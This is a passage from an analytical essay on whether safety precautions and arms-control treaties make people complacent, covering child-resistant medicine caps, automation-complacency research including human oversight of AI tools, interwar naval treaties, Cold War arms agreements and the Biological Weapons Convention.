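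He thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational parents could produce such a large effect, and concluded that the caps had lulled people into carelessness. The size of the effect is weak evidence for that, because when a precaution is all or nothing, a small change in its value can make many people drop it at once, as in the cupboard example.

Some of the behaviour Viscusi described may not be lulling. His 1985 follow-up, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, gives leaving the caps off bottles as an example of parental irresponsibility. But a cap that is hard for a child to open is also a nuisance for an adult with a headache, and someone who leaves it off for that reason may be fully aware of the danger. The remedy would then be a better cap, since this person would learn nothing from a warning against overconfidence.

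Later studies of poisonings suggest that ordinary inconvenience often plays a part. CDC's *Unintentional Ingestions of Prescription Drugs in Children Under Five Years Old* (1987) describes about 2,000 cases from nine American poison control centres. In 18 per cent of them, nobody had closed the cap properly. Of the 306 child-resistant containers families sent in for testing, 200 no longer worked, often because dried medicine had clogged the thread. Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, in *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (2020), found that in 51.5 per cent of prescription cases, the pills were out of their original packaging. People had moved them to a pill organiser as a reminder, packed them for a trip or dropped them on the floor. Trust in the cap was not among the common reasons, though people may not notice that they have become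 less careful.

Viscusi also conceded in 1985 that he could not separate the effect of the rule from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. His evidence for lulling is a shift in a trend around the time the rule took effect, and other causes could have produced that shift.

### The reply from death rates

Critics of safety regulation quickly began citing the lulling effect. In *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety?* (1991), Rubin wrote that there was "no reliable public evidence" that any policy of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, his former employer, had saved a life. He added that the rules on aspirin caps might have increased deaths.

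The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) soon produced evidence on deaths. Its *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that child-resistant packaging had saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin or prescription medicines since the early 1970s. CPSC staff credited the packaging with preventing up to 0.88 aspirin deaths and up to 1.27 prescription-drug deaths a year per million children under five, after allowing for the general fall in accidental child deaths, changes in how much medicine people took and a fall in aspirin deaths from overdoses given as treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported a later study by the commission's Gregory Rodgers, which found a 45 per cent drop in prescription-drug deaths and about 460 lives saved since 1974.

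The aspirin figure is the weaker of these estimates, because manufacturers had agreed at about the same time to sell flavoured baby aspirin in packs of no more than 36 tablets. Palmisano, in *Targeted Intervention in the Control of Accidental Drug Overdoses by Children* (1981), reports that aspirin deaths among under-fives fell by 63 per cent between 1972 and 1975, and credits both the caps and the smaller packs. Prescription drugs had no such limit on pack size, so their 45 per cent is better evidence for the caps. Some of it could still reflect better treatment of poisoning, because a comparison with other accidental deaths would not fully remove that effect. The commission was also judging a rule it enforced.

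Viscusi and the commission can both be right about the outcomes they measured, because he counted poisonings and it counted deaths. Most children who swallow a harmful substance come to little harm. The CDC article reports more than 500,000 exposures among under-fives in 1985 and 55 deaths from ingested poisons in 1983, or about one death for every 9,000 exposures. At that rate, 3,500 extra poisonings would cause less than one death a year. Even if the painkillers were ten times as deadly as the average substance, they would cause about four deaths a year. The commission published its figure of 700 lives saved in 1993, about two decades after the rules began, which works out to about 35 a year. The caps could therefore have led to more poisonings and still prevented far more deaths than they caused.

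Caps can also make a poisoning less serious without preventing it. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a 2026 review, describes caps as a way to delay a child until an adult can step in. If a child needs several minutes to open a bottle, an adult may step in after the child has swallowed two tablets instead of twenty.

The sources conflict on whether the packaging law reduced poisonings. The CDC article cites an analysis that found the law prevented 86,000 ingestions between 1974 and 1981, while Viscusi found no fall for the products it covered. Palmisano's figures show aspirin ingestions dropping by 41 per cent between 1972 and 1975, but child poisonings had been declining since the mid-1960s, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the caps caused the drop. Viscusi examined whether poisonings fell any faster once the caps arrived.

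Deaths matter more than the number of poisonings, and the evidence on deaths favours the caps. Lulling may well have happened, but the caps, its most famous example, probably did no net harm.

### Watching machines that rarely fail

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied lost vigilance more directly, to find out why British radar operators overlooked submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it. Nothing had reassured them about any danger, so attention can fade from monotony alone.

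Trust began to affect people's attention once machines took over part of the monitoring. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment in which participants used a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch did well, which suggests that the others had shifted their attention to the manual tasks.

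The researchers called this complacency, but the psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency, because anyone who divides their attention sensibly among several tasks will miss something. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often a person should have looked and show that they looked less often. This is again the question of which route people took, and few experiments answer it.

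Research on AI has the same gap. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while people with more confidence in their own skill reported more. The researchers relied on participants' own accounts of their effort and did not check whether participants' confidence in the AI was too high.

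Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found something like Viscusi's spillover among Polish doctors. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have become less watchful or lost some skill, but this was not a randomised trial, so the fall may instead reflect changes in their patients or workload.

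Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can approve each action or let the agent run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to keep watching and step in when something looks wrong, rather than check every step. Approval and interruption rates can't show whether they catch the serious mistakes.

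### Who has a reason to keep watching

Parents, simulator pilots and programmers all watch a danger themselves. With an international agreement the watching is spread over people with very different motives.

Most members of the public have little reason to follow an arms agreement closely, because doing so takes time and one voter's attention will hardly change what a government does. A reassuring headline may therefore be enough to end their interest. But many never paid much attention, so they have little vigilance to lose. An agreement seems most likely to lull the public after a scare, when people have been demanding action and a signature seems to provide it.

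Inspectors are paid to look, so they can't simply turn to something else. Mackworth's results suggest that their attention can still lapse, especially if they find nothing year after year. Managers can counter this, as airports do when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A weak agreement without verification has no inspectors, and may leave the job of looking to people who were already busy with something else.

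A defence ministry is unlikely to watch a rival less closely just because an agreement makes the danger seem handled. Its budget and standing depend partly on the threat, and its intelligence officers will get more blame for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm. These incentives remain after the agreement is signed, and can even push officials to exaggerate the danger.

Those who pay for monitoring can take the rational route. A finance minister or legislature may decide that a danger covered by an agreement no longer needs so many analysts, ships or satellites, and officials who remain as suspicious as ever will then see less. As with the medicine cupboard, the same precaution often covers several dangers. An analysis team that tracked a rival's missiles may also have followed its submarines, so cutting the team because of a missile agreement would weaken monitoring of both.

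## Whether interwar disarmament left the democracies unprepared

Critics of arms agreements most often cite the years between the two world wars. The main naval powers began signing treaties to limit their warships in 1922, and when war came, Britain, France and the United States were badly prepared. In a 1943 book, the American columnist Walter Lippmann blamed the disarmament movement for this, calling it "tragically successful in disarming the nations that believed in disarmament". The passage reappeared in Army Talks' *U.S. Foreign Policy* (1944), an abridgement that the American army printed for soldiers to discuss. Lippmann himself had praised the first treaty in newspaper editorials and attacked the admirals who objected, and he admitted in the book that he was ashamed of having done so.

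The writer Norman Podhoretz revived the charge when Ronald Reagan was considering a treaty with the Soviet Union to reduce nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk quotes his warning that the treaty would lead, as the naval treaties had, to "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side".

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, explains how this could have happened. Talks about tonnage and compliance drew the democracies' attention away from why Germany and Japan wanted weapons. Governments that had staked their reputations on a treaty were then slow to admit that another country was breaking it, because they would have had to tell voters they were less safe and ask them for more money.

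If the treaties did harm in this way, the democracies must have armed less than they would have without them, and trust in the treaties must be part of the reason.

### What the governments agreed

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers (capital ships) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. These figures come from the treaty's text. Some accounts, including one by the U.S. Navy, give 500,000 for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship for ten years. Aircraft carriers were limited separately, to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. These three governments also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific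 islands.

These terms were precise, but the treaty had no inspectors and no penalties. It also let a country build as many cruisers as it liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*).

In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact limited no weapons and had no means of enforcement. The American diplomat George Kennan later called it "meaningless and futile".

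The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap for the three largest navies by limiting their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and it extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936. A much larger conference on land, sea and air forces opened in Geneva in 1932. Germany demanded equal treatment, but France wanted guarantees against Germany first. Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference in October 1933, and the talks faded out in 1934 without an agreement. In 1935 Britain made a separate deal with Germany that allowed it a surface fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's.

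Podhoretz's contrast between democracies and totalitarian states fits only the last of these agreements well. None of the five governments that signed at Washington was a dictatorship at the time. Japan had a party cabinet and an alliance with Britain, and Mussolini did not take power in Italy until eight months later.

### Cuts that came before the treaties

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to assume that the empire "will not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years". International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* quotes this instruction and puts defence spending in 1919–20 at £692 million. The budget of April 1920 planned about £230 million for the next year. Most of that fall was ordinary demobilisation after a world war, but the Admiralty also suspended orders for new ships and cut its battle fleet to twenty fully commissioned capital ships.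 All this happened more than a year before the United States issued invitations to the Washington Naval Conference.

The rule outlasted several governments. Hansard (1924) records an MP asking the new Labour prime minister whether he would endorse it, as the two previous governments had. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury and later a fierce critic of disarmament, decided that the cabinet should renew it every year. It ended in March 1932, after Japan invaded Manchuria. The rule had less effect in the 1920s than many histories suggest, and it may have reflected ministers' existing wish to economise more than it caused them to do so.

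Congress was also cutting the army before the Washington conference met. By the middle of 1921 it had voted to pay for about 150,000 men, roughly half of what it had authorised a year before. That May the Senate voted 74 to 0 for talks with Britain and Japan on reducing naval spending. The senators wanted to spend less, and the conference was partly a way to do so without falling behind the other two navies.

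According to Classics of Strategy's *American Classics*, Lippmann's book argues that the problem began in 1898, when the United States took on commitments in the Pacific that it never built the power to defend. He thought disarmament was one of several illusions that had kept Americans from noticing this gap.

Defence spending was already low before the treaties, so they cannot have been the original cause. They could still have prolonged it by making low spending look safe after it had stopped being safe.

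### What the three navies built

Cruisers provide the best evidence on this question because each government could build as many as it wanted until 1930. The table shows the number of new heavy cruisers, with 8-inch guns, that each navy had completed by the end of the year shown.

| End of year | United States | Britain and Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1928 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
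| 1930 | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| 1932 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| 1934 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Limit agreed in 1930 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

Britain did not disarm in heavy cruisers. It had more of them than Japan from 1928 onwards and reached its treaty limit in 1931. The critics' account fits the United States much better. At the end of 1932 it had nine heavy cruisers to Japan's twelve, although the London treaty allowed it three for every two of Japan's. It had also used only about half of its carrier allowance, while Japan had used about two-thirds. By the usual estimate, the American fleet as a whole was at about 65 per cent of treaty strength when Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, and the Japanese fleet was at about 95 per cent.

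A limit cannot by itself stop a country from building up to it. If the treaties caused the American shortfall, they must have done so by persuading Congress or the public that more ships were unnecessary. U.S. Naval Institute (1925) did complain that an "amazing number" of Americans had come to believe in disarming by example while other countries modernised their forces. But it blamed pacifist lecturers, and conceded that no country was yet racing to arm as Germany had before 1914.

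Two Senate votes in early 1929 test more directly whether agreements made the democracies complacent. In January the Senate approved the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war, by 85 to 1. Three weeks later it voted to build fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier. Senators thus chose to expand the navy just after approving the agreement most likely to make them complacent.

The critics can also cite the same cruisers. Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers but failed to agree, largely because Britain wanted many small ones to guard its trade routes and the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. Support for the cruiser bill grew out of that failure. After the London conference succeeded in 1930, Congress approved no new building programme until 1933. Americans therefore built more after the failed talks than after the successful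 ones, as the lulling argument predicts. But the London treaty took effect as the Depression was reducing federal revenue, and either could explain the pause.

When American naval building resumed, the treaty limits helped the navy's supporters. The Vinson–Trammell Act of 1934 authorised a fleet as large as the treaties allowed. Congress could respectably aim for a ceiling agreed with Japan, and supporters could easily argue for more ships because the navy was well below it.

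The treaty limits did hold the democracies back in capital ships. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed it, which strongly suggests that it would have started sooner without them. Shipyards and armour makers had by then gone more than a decade with few orders. Some had closed or dismissed skilled workers, and when Britain rearmed it had to buy armour plate for its new carriers from Czechoslovakia. This was probably the most lasting harm the treaties did to Britain, but it came from keeping to them rather than from false assurance, and would have been much the same if every admiral had distrusted the treaties.

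### Displacement into cruisers

Displacement, the shift of effort from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free, began almost at once. Most cruisers before 1922 were well below 10,000 tons. The Washington limit of 10,000 tons quickly became the standard size, since no navy wanted to send a smaller ship against one built to the maximum. The first American cruisers designed under the treaty, the two ships of the *Pensacola* class, were about 9,100 tons each and carried ten 8-inch guns.

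After the London treaty limited heavy cruisers as well, Japan designed the *Mogami* class with fifteen smaller guns, so that the ships counted as light cruisers. The United States replied with a similar class. Japan later gave the *Mogami* ships 8-inch guns.

This rivalry used up some of the money the Washington treaty had saved, and it soured relations between Britain and the United States, which had no serious reason to fight each other. But a cruiser cost far less than a battleship, so only part of the savings went into cruisers. The rivalry also fits poorly with the idea that the treaty made governments complacent, because admirals who were designing ships right up to the limit were plainly still thinking about war.

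### Broken limits and the trust placed in them

Dodge's best evidence of false assurance concerns the German battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany said displaced 35,000 tons but actually displaced 41,700. Thomas Phillips, the Admiralty's director of plans, had helped negotiate the 1935 agreement with Germany. When doubts arose about the ship's displacement, he answered that Britain's main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence service's estimates and accepted the real figure only after the ship had sunk. The heavy cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was almost 50% heavier than its official 10,000 tons.

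These officials believed a false figure, and their stake in the agreement may well have made them easier to deceive. The agreement did not stop Britain from rearming at sea, since naval spending rose from about £57 million in 1934–35 to about £102 million in 1937–38. But it may have affected ship design, because Britain kept its new battleships close to 35,000 tons while the *Bismarck*'s design grew larger.

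Dodge also writes that Japan and Germany built well beyond the tonnage the Washington agreements permitted. Several Japanese cruisers did exceed their declared size, but Germany was never a party to the Washington treaty. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed in 1919, limited German forces until Hitler openly rejected those limits in 1935. For several years Allied inspectors could go almost anywhere in Germany, and they found violations. The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, whom Dodge quotes, thought that inspection lapsed after 1925 because governments had no will to enforce it. Those governments had the evidence and chose not to act, so the problem can't have been that a signed treaty had reassured them.

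### Other reasons for doing little

Dodge concedes that the agreements made it easier for democracies to justify disarmament "that they wanted to pursue anyway" because the First World War had exhausted them and the Depression then squeezed their budgets. This is a much weaker claim than Lippmann's, since it makes the treaties an excuse for disarmament.

The Depression has the best documented effect in Britain. When the cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule in 1932, it warned the services that this did not justify higher spending without regard to the economic crisis. It was also waiting to see what the Geneva conference would produce. Serious planning for rearmament began only in late 1933, after Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference. The conference may therefore have delayed British rearmament by as much as a year and a half, though with so little money available, ministers probably would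 not have used all of that time well.

No treaty limited the British or American armies, yet they were in worse shape than the fleets, which suggests that the naval treaties were not the main cause of unpreparedness. In 1922 Congress cut the American army again, to 125,000 enlisted men, and it was still small and poorly equipped when Germany invaded Poland in 1939. The army cuts had begun before the Washington conference met, so they did not start because reassurance about the sea had spread to the land, in the way Viscusi thought parents' trust in aspirin caps spread to other bottles. Isolationism explains the cuts better, because voters who did not intend to fight in Europe again saw little use for an army able to fight there.

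Fear of another war, which is nearly the opposite of false assurance, also pushed governments towards disarmament. In *The 1932 Disarmament Conference*, published in The Nation, Albert Einstein compared modern technology in his generation's hands to a razor held by a three-year-old. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". People who talked like this wanted disarmament because they thought the danger was enormous. After the Geneva talks failed, the same fear of bombing helped make the air force the first priority of British rearmament.

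Dodge quotes Churchill as complaining in 1932 that disarmament talks had taught the leading men of every country to worry about technical comparisons they would otherwise never have heard of, and so had made them more suspicious and war more likely. He may have been right, but this is not lulling either, because negotiations that alarm governments do not also make them complacent, unless they alarm some people and lull others.

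### How the limits affected Japan

Critics usually focus on the democracies' concessions and overlook Japan's. Before the Washington conference, Japan was planning a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, and its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw an advantage in mutual limits. As the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, he recognised that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, making it less of a threat. Japan could not win an unrestricted naval race against a much larger economy, and the treaty guaranteed it 60 per cent of American strength in capital ships.

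Historians disagree about who gained more. Correlli Barnett's *The Collapse of British Power* (1972) treats the Washington treaty as a disaster for Britain, which gave up both naval supremacy and its Japanese alliance. Robert Gordon Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) is also critical of the effect of naval limits on American security. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) is more favourable, crediting the Washington settlement with easing rivalry in the Pacific because it dealt with political disputes as well as ships. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Conference* (2022), an essay from Dodge's institute, likewise describes the political and military issues as connected throughout.

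Events after the limits lapsed suggest that they had restrained both sides. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the system, and was free to build from 1937. The United States eventually responded with far larger programmes, including an act of July 1940 to expand its fleet by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners then expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. The treaty ratio of 60 per cent, which many Japanese officers had called a humiliation, was twice what they could expect from open competition. Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) connects the renewed naval race with Japan's decision to go to war.

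That comparison assumes the United States was willing to compete, which it was not in the 1920s. Without a treaty, Congress might have left American battleships unfinished while Japan completed some of its own. In that case the treaty benefited the United States, because Japan cancelled ships in return for the United States cancelling ones that might never have entered service.

The promise not to fortify Pacific islands shows how hard it is to blame a treaty for the lack of defences that a legislature didn't want to fund. Critics have long said that the promise left Guam and the Philippines open to attack, and it did forbid the United States to strengthen its bases there from 1922 until it expired at the end of 1936. But in February 1939, with Japan at war in China, the House of Representatives still voted down $5 million to improve the harbour at Guam. The naval treaties did cause gaps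 in battleships and in the industry that built them. They also gave politicians a good excuse for much of the democracies' other unpreparedness, but the Guam vote suggests that many would have opposed the spending anyway.

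## Whether Cold War arms treaties lulled governments

The Cold War is a better test than the interwar years of whether arms treaties lull governments. From 1963, the United States made a series of arms agreements with the Soviet Union, and each time critics warned that signing would make the country careless. Their predictions can be compared with what Congress and the armed forces did next.

### The fear of euphoria in 1963

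The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on it in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate that they could accept its military disadvantages. They worried most about the mood in the West, the subject of Maxwell Taylor's warning about euphoria.

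Other witnesses shared the worry. Arms Control Wonk quotes the political scientist Robert Strausz-Hupé, who thought the treaty's "psychological atmosphere" was among its greatest dangers. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, doubted whether the country "can or would" keep its nuclear superiority, according to Time's *Of Treaties & Togas* (1963). The first doubt was about testing and technology, and the second was about lulling.

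The Chiefs made their support conditional on four "safeguards", which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) lists. The government had to run an aggressive programme of underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories modern enough to attract good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting other countries' tests. Senator Henry Jackson wanted more than Taylor's word, and Time reported that he had the Armed Services Committee ask the Chiefs for their specific requirements in writing. President Kennedy then gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

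The safeguards were a sensible answer to the fear that the treaty would lull the government. The Joint Chiefs named the precautions they expected to lapse and got a public promise to keep them.

The United States kept its promise to continue underground testing, the most important precaution. It conducted more than 700 underground tests after the treaty, over twice as many as all its tests before it. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, credited this programme with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible and said they would otherwise have been "a fraction as effective".

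The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests did not last as well. President Ford reduced it in 1976 to keeping a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it altogether. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ford made his decision because underground tests had turned out to be good enough, readiness was expensive, and voters would probably have hated a return to fallout. If officials dropped the precaution because they no longer needed it, the treaty had not lulled them.

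One possible sign of euphoria is that the defence budget fell from about $55 billion in 1964 to $51 billion in 1965, before the war in Vietnam pushed it up again. Power's fear about superiority also came true. The United States stopped adding land-based long-range missiles in 1967, and the Soviet Union had more of them within a few years. However, the treaty did not limit missiles, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had his own reason for stopping at about a thousand. He thought the force could already destroy the Soviet Union after absorbing an attack, so more missiles would add little. He might have been wrong, but his reasoning did not depend on trusting the treaty.

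The treaty had a clearer effect on people who wanted more arms control. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* concludes that the treaty, by ending atmospheric tests, reduced the pressure that the anti-nuclear movement had helped to create for a complete ban, and that governments made little serious effort to get one for the next 14 years. A practitioner writing in the Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes a similar complacency among negotiators, who come to feel that they need only implement existing treaties. If so, Taylor was right that a treaty could make people relax, though mostly not the people he was worried about.

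### Kissinger's answer

The next big argument came in 1972, over two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each superpower only a token defence against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement held the number of launchers for such missiles at roughly existing levels for five years.

Richard Nixon told members of Congress at the White House that he was not asking them to accept the arms agreements on "blind faith", according to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011). Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, took their questions and acknowledged that some people accepted the terms but feared the euphoria that might follow. He replied that the deepest question was "not whether we can trust the Soviets, but whether we can trust ourselves". He thought it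 wrong to maintain tension just to win funding for weapons that the country needed anyway to survive.

In this reply, Kissinger held governments responsible for preventing euphoria but did not deny that it could happen. If a defence programme is necessary, he argued, a government should be able to persuade voters of that without a permanent crisis. This is a reasonable thing to ask, but a critic could accept it and still predict that the government would fail.

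American defence spending did fall, from about 9 per cent of national output in 1968 to about 6.5 per cent in 1972 and 4.5 per cent in 1979. More than half of that drop came before SALT I, as troops left Vietnam. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* adds that support in Congress for missile defence and for defence spending in general was already shaky during the talks, which was one reason the White House felt pressure to reach an agreement. Low spending therefore helped to produce SALT I, rather than resulting from it.

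Missile defence is the critics' best example from this period. The ABM Treaty let the United States keep one defended site, but Congress gave up more than the treaty required by shutting down the North Dakota site soon after it opened. Many senators already doubted that the system would work before the treaty, however. In August 1969, almost three years earlier, an attempt to stop the whole project failed on a 50–50 Senate vote. A hundred interceptors looked even less useful once Soviet missiles began to carry several warheads each.

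Voters do not seem to have relaxed for long either. In the General Social Survey, a regular poll of American adults, the share who thought the country spent too little on the military rose from about 11 per cent in 1973 to 27 per cent in 1978 and 56 per cent in 1980. The hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan explain much of the last jump, and the war in Vietnam probably explains why the figure started so low. Still, support for more military spending grew in the years after SALT I, when lulling should have been at its strongest.

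Taylor had also worried about the allies, and Strausz-Hupé, later the American ambassador to NATO, predicted that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would "nail down the lid on the coffin of NATO". In 1977 NATO's members agreed to aim to increase their defence budgets by 3 per cent a year after inflation. Several missed the target, but euphoric governments would hardly have set it.

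### What the studies found

In *Superpower Arms Control*, Carnesale and Haass (1987) compared common claims about arms control with the history of actual agreements, with a chapter on their "lulling and stimulating effects". Critics had predicted that agreements would lull the United States into spending less on defence. The review in *Foreign Affairs* summed up the book's answer as "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which commissioned the study, might seem to have had a stake in the result, but Kenneth Adelman, who ran the agency at the time, was a well-known sceptic of arms control.

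Spending is a fair measure because critics such as Norman Podhoretz said it would fall, but it is a crude one. Nuclear forces took up a small part of the American defence budget, so Congress could have neglected them without much effect on the total, and the Vietnam War changed the total far more than any treaty was likely to. The finding is evidence against a large, general loss of effort, but weaker evidence against a small loss or one confined to a particular kind of weapon.

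*Arms control agreements*, a thesis from the University of Rochester, covers a much longer period, using statistics on military spending and international disputes before and after treaties between 1816 and 1987. It separates "peace" treaties, which limit armaments, from "war" treaties, which set humanitarian rules for fighting. After both types, governments restrained military spending for about three years, then resumed their build-ups.

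The timing of peace treaties seems to explain the three years of restraint better than lulling does. In the thesis, spending was usually already falling before a peace treaty, and governments tended to sign such treaties when spending and tension were low. Von Stein found the same selection effect in the monetary treaty.

Spending also slowed after the war treaties, even though a rule about how to treat prisoners gives no government a reason to think an attack less likely. Reassurance is therefore a poor explanation for the slowdown in at least half of the comparison. A simpler possibility is that governments signed war treaties during military build-ups, when spending was unusually high, and that it then gradually returned towards normal.

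Even if treaties did cause the restraint, they may not have left anyone worse off. Such treaties are meant to limit arms, and two rivals who both spend less may be as safe as before. The harm critics describe occurs only if one side slows down while the other does not, and a general pattern in military spending doesn't show whether that happened. The later build-ups are evidence against the idea that a treaty makes governments permanently complacent.

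### How agreements led to new weapons

The "stimulating" effect has a political cause. A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president usually has to win over some senators who distrust it. The Congressional Research Service points out that debate on treaties rarely changes votes, but bargaining often does. A senator who thinks a treaty makes little difference can still ask for something in return for supporting it, often a weapons programme.

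This happened again with SALT I. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Congress that his support for the agreements depended on money for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. William Van Cleave, who had been on the American negotiating team, saw an "apparent inconsistency" in promising that SALT I would make the country safer, but only if Congress also paid for weapons that it still allowed. His objection is strong against anyone who had promised that the agreements would save money. But lulling was unlikely, because the officials asking Congress to approve the agreements kept telling it that they were not enough.

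Barack Obama's administration made a larger version of the same bargain in 2010 to get New START through the Senate. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In return for the Senate's support, the administration promised to replace the ageing submarines, bombers and land-based missiles that carry American warheads, and planned to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain the warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, but the replacement programme continues, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend about $946 billion on operating and modernising its nuclear forces between 2025 and 2034.

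Agreements can also lead to new weapons through displacement. SALT I limited launchers, so a missile with ten warheads counted the same as a missile with one. Three years later the Harvard scientist Paul Doty wrote that adding warheads had become "the major occupation of both strategic establishments". Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, puts Soviet strategic weapons at about 2,500 in 1972 and more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. SALT I was not the only cause of the buildup, because the United States had already begun to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. But the limit on launchers gave each side a stronger reason to put more warheads on each missile.

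Negotiators sometimes supported new weapons in order to trade them away. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* discusses the claim that spending on nuclear weapons helps to win agreements. The usual example is the ABM Treaty, because Congress had approved money for missile defences before the Soviet Union agreed to limit them. This approach doesn't always work. In 1972 the United States announced a long-range cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon that SALT I did not cover. Kissinger had backed it partly as a bargaining chip, but then found that the Pentagon wanted to keep it.

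*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) divides supporters of arms control into those who want to shrink arsenals, those who want to make a surprise attack less tempting, and those who want to give their own country an edge. The ABM Treaty passed because it offered something to all three groups. Officials who support a treaty because it might hold back a rival are still competing, so they have no reason to relax once it is signed.

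A government stimulated to build more weapons had not been lulled, but whether that is good news depends on what one thinks the danger is. A critic like Van Cleave thought the new submarines and bombers kept the country safe, so for him a treaty that helped to pay for them had at least that in its favour. For someone who thinks the weapons are the danger, the side-payments offset some of the treaty's benefit, and the promised programmes could in principle add more risk than the limits remove.

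### The Biological Weapons Convention

The hardest case for that conclusion is the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Governments began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, but in the early 1970s Soviet leaders secretly began greatly expanding their germ weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian network of laboratories called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

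The convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union. Showing that it also lulled the West requires finding something that Western governments stopped doing because they trusted it.

The United States would probably have given up its germ weapons even without the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon renounced them in November 1969, more than two years before anyone signed the convention. His advisers' reasons did not depend on Soviet honesty. They thought that germ weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons and, being cheap, would mostly help countries without them.

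Western governments also remained suspicious, though little came of it. In the autumn of 1975, months after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, American newspapers reported that officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking it. Jimmy Carter's administration questioned Moscow about Sverdlovsk in 1980, and Ronald Reagan's accused it of keeping an offensive programme. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat laboratory, defected in 1989. Trust in the convention may have made intelligence agencies look less hard, but germ weapons are also unusually easy to hide, because a plant that makes them can look from above like a vaccine plant.

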